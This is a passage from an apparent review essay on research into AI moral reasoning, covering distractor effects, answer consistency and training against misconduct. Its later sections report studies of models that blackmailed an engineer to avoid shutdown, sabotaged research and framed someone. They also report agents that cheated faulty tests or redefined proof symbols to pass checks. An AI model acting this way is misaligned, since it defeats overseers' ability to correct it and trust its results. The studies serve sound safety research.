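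The results in the other four rows are harder to explain, because these models are small by current standards, with three to eight billion weights, and their ordinary answers are much weaker. Yet Llama 3.1 8B's lists covered more of the experts' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the moral considerations in a dilemma.

The measure may also be too easy. A list that mentions honesty, consent, long-term trust and the effects on everybody involved will cover a good part of almost any expert's list. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's list for one dilemma with the experts' list for an unrelated one. If the coverage stayed high, the test would show that the model knows what often matters, but not that it can tell what matters in a particular dilemma.

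The judge also applied a different test to each column. It decided whether an ordinary answer met a criterion, but for a list it decided only whether the criterion's underlying moral point appeared anywhere, which may be easier to satisfy. The judge is also not especially accurate. *MOREBENCH* had compared its decisions about ordinary answers with those of human experts, and the judge's lowest score on F1, a common measure of accuracy, was about 76 out of 100.

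Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the experts made. About four-fifths of the difference came from points about practical wisdom, framing and admitting uncertainty, such as advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion. The models also made more points about duties, rights and autonomy (397 to 237), while the two sides made nearly the same number about consequences.

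Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the experts' criteria required one specific line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite criteria in more general terms and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The rewrite changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow, but the new version hardly separates weak models from strong ones. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Making the criteria more general may also weaken those that test whether a model identifies what is particular to a case.

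Zhu and Lazar claim only that models are good at analysing structured dilemmas, and accept that the same models might fail in messier settings. Lazar also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues. Both sets of results could be right, because a model might name nearly every consideration in a dilemma written up for it but miss the same considerations in a rambling account of someone's week.

### Irrelevant details

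Psychologists have found that irrelevant details can affect how people behave. In one experiment, people were more helpful when they could smell something pleasant, such as cinnamon rolls.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in models. They collected 30 short passages and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. A model might read about a foul smell and then have to choose between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring them.

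In cases with a clear right answer, irrelevant, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B an average of 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. They made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made some models more sensitive to that context.

For Llama, at least 20 of the 30 points came from putting *any* irrelevant passage in front of the case, since an unpleasant passage lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than a neutral one did. For Gemma, the unpleasantness did matter, since neutral passages did not make its judgements harsher.

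A shift in probability doesn't always change the verdict. If the probability of helping the victim falls from 98 to 68 per cent, the model will still usually help. Three of the four models in the main experiments had only three or four billion weights. The effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, were consistently smaller, and Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to more powerful models.

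Qwen3 4B's written reasoning suggests that models may be going wrong by predicting what someone *would* do instead of working out what the person *should* do. After reading about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, the model reasoned that this might have put the user in a bad mood and so might influence the user's decision. The imitator in the test about Nadia's promise would make the same mistake.

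It isn't always obvious which details are irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes tests that make the suffering in a story more vivid, or make the person in need someone close to the decision-maker. Vivid wording may add no new reason to help. But many people think they owe more to a sister than to a stranger, so a model that changed its verdict for a sister might be weighing reasons properly.

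### Contradictions between answers

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in models' answers. They wrote four scenarios and asked three small models about each one using nine prompts, three for each of three schools of ethics. With the help of AI agents, they translated the answers into modal logic and compared them in pairs within each school. They report contradictions in up to 78 per cent of pairs.

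This figure comes from 7 of the 9 pairs for one scenario under one school, with prompts about duty. In the scenario, a woman with dementia is dying and keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Over the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Some of these conflicts are doubtful. One of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the dying woman made the right choice depend on motives and consequences. Another made it depend on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues treat the two answers as inconsistent because the conditions differ, but a person could easily accept both.

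In a second example, Llama called it "morally justifiable" and "morally correct" to give library funding to small branches, but said in another answer that favouring busy branches could be justifiable. Nokhiz and colleagues translated the first answer as an *obligation* to fund the small branches, which the second answer contradicts. If the first answer meant only that funding them was permitted, there is no contradiction, because an act and its alternative can both be permitted. Translating a sentence into a formula therefore takes judgement, as writing a maxim does.

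The prompts also differed in which duty they mentioned. One asked whether it was right to lie to the woman, given the duty to tell the truth, and another asked whether it was right to tell her the truth, given the duty to protect her from harm. A model that gives extra weight to whichever duty the prompt mentions is weighing duties badly, but its answers don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Knowing what is wrong and doing it

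In a fictional scenario Anthropic used as a test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that a man about to shut the model down is having an affair. Models that chose to threaten him often wrote that this could be considered blackmail, or called it an ethical grey area. They went ahead because being shut down would stop them from pursuing their goal.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this kind of behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They compared several sets of training examples:

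- Examples of good conduct in about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests reduced misbehaviour to 15 per cent.
- Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1 per cent.
- Conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice also reduced it to about 1 per cent, with only 3 million tokens.

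The advice conversations are the most interesting because they didn't resemble the tests. In training, the model discussed other people's dilemmas, and afterwards it behaved better in its own dilemmas and on a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. A model can therefore pass a test of conduct because its training covered similar scenarios.

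These results don't show that Claude learned moral reasons and now acts on them, because the sets of examples differed in more than whether they included reasons. Claude had also rewritten each answer in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the tone and care of the answers as well as the reasons in them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain several of their results, and they didn't establish that the reasons the model gives are the ones that produce its behaviour.

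In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the name should have been irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs in fiction often do. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. These findings make it harder to argue that the principles are the model's own. Jo's question of who the "I" is would be easier to answer if the model kept the same principles under any name.

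Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical training in how to behave can still end up with different values, depending on the documents about values that they trained on beforehand. As with Velleman's two shopkeepers, the behaviour alone doesn't show which principle to learn.

### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Good conduct may also depend on what others are doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with AI agents that solved programming problems. Some problems came with a faulty automatic test. The agents had instructions not to cheat on the test and could report the fault instead.

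Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) describes an experiment in which 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only legitimate work. In another experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated even though a reviewer rejected almost every cheat.

Both groups in the first experiment had the same rule against cheating, but they saw different evidence that cheating worked. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper might react the same way if he saw a rival overcharge children and get away with it. That evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because about a third of the agents cheated even when a reviewer was rejecting cheats. Some of them may have copied an example.

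The first 14 experiments all used the same model, so most of the results describe that model rather than AI agents in general. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which agents wrote mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One agent discovered that it could change what the symbols in a theorem meant, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its wording. Someone could similarly get a murder past Kant's test by describing it as the destruction of some cells. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good technique.

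### Is this alignment shallow?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that failures of this kind occur because current training disposes models to follow norms, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, without giving them the ability to deliberate when the norms conflict. A user can exploit this by setting one norm against another, for example by presenting a dangerous request as the only way to help somebody.

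The results from Kutasov and colleagues support part of this argument, because training on thousands of examples of good conduct with little ethical reasoning had only a modest effect on misbehaviour. But the advice conversations are evidence against the stronger claim that training can produce only shallow dispositions, because their effect carried over to a very different kind of situation. A defender of Millière could reply that the model has acquired a broader disposition, not an ability to deliberate. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to give the model a conflict that its principles don't resolve and see whether it responded to good arguments on each side.

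### Abilities that remain untested

The studies tested different models, so their results can't be combined into a profile of any one system. The evidence about finding relevant facts comes from early 2025 models, most of the evidence about consistency from very small models, and much of the evidence about conduct from Claude. A model that does well in one of these areas might do badly in another.

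There is little evidence about whether models ask for missing facts when they need them. Kilov and colleagues asked every respondent what further information would help, so a model never had to decide whether to ask a question or give a verdict. A model could list missing facts well when asked and still advise a user to break a promise without asking who would be hurt.

Tests have only partly examined how models weigh moral considerations. A model can assign 60 points to honesty and 40 to kindness, but its verdict may not follow those weights. Kilov and colleagues did not test this by varying the stakes. Similarly, the judge in *MOREBENCH* checked whether an answer mentioned a consideration, but not whether the conclusion depended on it.

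None of these experiments tested whether a model can revise a principle for a good reason. Kutasov and colleagues changed Claude's behaviour through training, but the developers chose the principles and the model had no opportunity to reject them.
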